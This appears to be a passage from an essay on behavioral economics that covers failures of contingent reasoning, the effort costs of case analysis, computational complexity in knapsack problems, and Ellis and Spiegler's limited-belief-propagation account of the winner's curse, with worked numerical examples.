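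If a person had a settled preference for the known urn, reminding her which states matter should not change her choice. If her choice does change, that suggests she had not thought about which states matter. This inference is weaker for Ellsberg's urns than for auctions. A bidder who stops overbidding earns more, which is good evidence that she was making a mistake. With the urns, neither choice is better by an agreed measure, and the reminder may have created a preference instead of revealing one.

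Giving people more information does not seem to have the same effect. *The impact of statistical learning on violations of the sure-thing principle* reports an experiment in which violations of Savage's theory did not become less common when statistical learning reduced the ambiguity of the problem.

Martínez-Marquina, Niederle and Vespa (2019), in *Failures in Contingent Reasoning*, go further by removing the uncertainty while keeping the cases. In their problem, which Ellis and Spiegler (2026) describe in *Limited Belief Propagation and Contingent Thinking*, the subject offers to buy a company. The company has either a low or a high value to its owner, with equal probability, and is worth 50% more to the subject. The subject names a price without knowing the owner's value, and the owner, who knows it, accepts any price at least that high.

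Suppose the two values are 20 and 120. If the buyer offers 20, she buys the company only if its value is 20. It is then worth 30 to her, so she gains 10 half the time. If she offers 120, she always buys, and she loses 90 if the value is 20 or gains 60 if it is 120. In the other version, she knows there are two companies, one of each value, and she makes a single offer that applies to both.

| Offer | One company of uncertain value: average gain | Two companies of known value: total gain |
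|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 10 |
| 120 | −15 | −30 |

The best offer in both versions is 20, the low value. Offering the low value is best whenever the high value is more than twice as large. In earlier experiments with the uncertain version, most subjects offered more than that. People do better when both values are certain, and Martínez-Marquina and colleagues attribute a substantial part of the difficulty of contingent reasoning to the lack of certainty. Risk aversion can't explain the improvement, because 20 is also the safer offer.

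A fixed amount of effort per case also can't explain why people do worse in the uncertain version, because both versions have the same two cases, with the same sums to do in each. If effort is the reason, thinking about a company that might have a high value must take more effort than thinking about one that does. That extra effort would come from treating something as a mere possibility, and the number of cases doesn't measure it.

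### What higher stakes would show

People who choose better when the cases are laid out for them may have been unable to do the analysis themselves, or may not have noticed that it was needed, rather than deciding that it was too much trouble. For example, a subject who offers 120 because the company is worth 105 to her on average may think she has finished the problem.

Raising the stakes could help separate these explanations. In the example with one company, offering 120 instead of 20 costs the subject 20 units on average, which is 20 cents if a unit is a cent and $20 if it is a dollar. Someone who would do the analysis only to save a dollar or more should make the mistake in the first case and avoid it in the second. Someone who can't do the analysis, or doesn't see the need for it, would make the mistake both times. The test is not perfect, because a large prize may also lead a person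 to notice a problem she had overlooked, even if she never weighed effort against money.

Some studies of the repeated gamble varied the amounts, but none shows whether higher stakes reduce the disjunction effect. Kühberger and colleagues used smaller amounts and real money, but found no effect in any version, so they could not test whether higher stakes reduce it. Broekaert and colleagues varied the payoffs, but their gambles were simulated, so larger payoffs may not have made careful thought more worthwhile. They also say that no earlier work on the effect had examined response times. Response times could show whether people think for longer when more is at stake.

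### Effort in knapsack problems

In a knapsack problem, a person can see every value and weight, and a more valuable selection is better by definition. So if she misses the best selection, her taste or missing information can't explain it. Experimenters can also make the problem harder without adding any uncertain events.

Bossaerts and colleagues, whose argument about intractability relied on such problems, also cite experimental evidence that the theory of computational complexity applies to people as well as computers. *Decision-Making when Computational Complexity Drives Uncertainty* (Bossaerts, 2026) reviews two decades of this research and reports that the theory helps to predict how well people do on different kinds of problem and how much effort they make. Within one kind of problem, performance and effort also seem to follow the theory's measures of how hard each instance is. For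 example, the ten items for the hiker's knapsack are harder than ten items that he can simply pack from the left.

Bossaerts also discusses evidence that people do not decide in advance how much effort to put into a hard choice. Early brain signals do not correlate with measures of difficulty that an experimenter can calculate beforehand. People seem to discover how hard an instance is by working on it, so the preceding evidence may not support the view that they weigh the effort of thinking against its benefits.

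This is a problem for an agent who sets a budget of three hours before she begins, as in Conlisk's version. It is less of a problem for one like the businessman, who decides after each analysis whether to continue. But even he chose his policy by assigning probabilities to the results, and Bossaerts concludes that people do not deal with this kind of uncertainty as rational decision theory prescribes. They also do not simply avoid it, as they would if they treated it like the unknown urn.

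He adds that people approach hard problems in very different ways, so members of a group can gain a lot by sharing what they find. Some market designs seem extremely effective at getting people to do this. Experiments on people working alone may therefore overstate how much case analysis each person has to do in ordinary life.

### Observed and hypothetical facts

Ellis and Spiegler propose a model in which an agent draws fewer conclusions from hypothetical facts than from observed ones. She represents her problem as a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. She has observed or chosen the values of some variables and works out the rest one at a time, using only some of the paths through the graph each time. In a version they use repeatedly, information travels a limited number of steps from an observed or chosen variable, with or against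 the arrows, and does not travel from a hypothetical one.

Their main example is an auction with two bidders. Each bidder receives a signal, t₁ or t₂, that is independent of the other's, and the object is worth t₁ + t₂ to whoever wins it. The higher bid wins, and the winner pays the amount of the losing bid. If b₁ and b₂ are the bids and z is the outcome, the graph is

t₁ → b₁ → z ← b₂ ← t₂.

The first bidder knows her signal and her bid. To judge the bid correctly, she has to find the probability of winning, then work out what the other bid must be like if she wins, and then infer the other signal from that bid:

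p(z given b₁) × p(b₂ given b₁ and z) × p(t₂ given b₂).

Suppose she can reason only two steps from what she knows and not at all from hypothetical facts. She can still work out how likely her bid is to win. The other bid is two steps away, but her own bid tells her nothing about it unless she also supposes that she has won, and winning is hypothetical. The other signal is further away still. Her beliefs are therefore

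p(z given b₁) × p(b₂) × p(t₂),

which treat the other bidder's bid and signal as unrelated to whether she wins.

We can use numbers to see what this costs her. Suppose her signal is 40 and the other bidder's is equally likely to be 0, 30 or 60. The other bidder always bids twice their own signal.

| Other signal | Other bid | Worth of the object | Gain from winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
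| 30 | 60 | 70 | 10 |
| 60 | 120 | 100 | −20 |

She should bid between 60 and 120, for example 80. She then wins in the first two rows, and her average gain is (40 + 10)/3, or about 16.7. But with her limited beliefs, she expects the object to be worth 40 + 30 = 70 and the price to be 60 whenever she wins. She therefore thinks each win gains her 10, and bids more than 120 to be sure of winning. She then also wins in the last row, which lowers her average gain to 10. Economists call this mistake the winner's curse.

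If she could see the other bid of 120, she could infer in one step the signal of 60 that produced it, and she would know not to pay 120 for an object worth 100. Ellis and Spiegler use this to explain why people bid more sensibly in auctions where the price rises in public. They find the same pattern in other experiments. Committee members, for instance, make better use of what the other votes imply if they see them before voting.

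The model also suggests that people find two companies of known value easier than one of uncertain value partly because certainty removes a step of reasoning. With one company, the subject has to infer what a hypothetical acceptance by the owner would imply about the company's value. With two companies whose values she knows, she only has to work out which owners would accept.

The limit has to change from one experiment to another, which is one weakness of the model. An agent who can reason two steps from her own offer solves the problem with one company, so to explain the mistakes people make there, the model needs a shorter limit or a path that she overlooks. But traders in another experiment learn from a price they can see, which takes two steps in the model. Ellis and Spiegler allow for such differences, and mention that people may find it especially hard to reason about a variable with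 two causes. This flexibility makes it easier to fit the model to old results than to refute it.

The model limits the agent's inferences without putting a price on them, since her payoffs do not appear in the formula for her beliefs.

Ellis and Spiegler suggest testing the model with Kakuro, a puzzle in which the player fills a grid with numbers so that each row and column has a given sum. Suppose a row of two cells adds up to 9, a column of two cells adds up to 12, and they share one cell. If the player learns that the shared cell is 5, she can find the other two, 4 and 7, directly from the sums. If she instead learns that the row's other cell is 4, she must first infer the shared 5 and then use it to find the 7. A perfect reasoner can solve the grid with either hint, but the model predicts that people will find the first more useful. An experimenter could also vary the payment for a correct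 solution. If people skip the extra step to avoid effort, a large enough payment should make the hints equally useful, whereas the difference would remain if their reasoning has a fixed limit.
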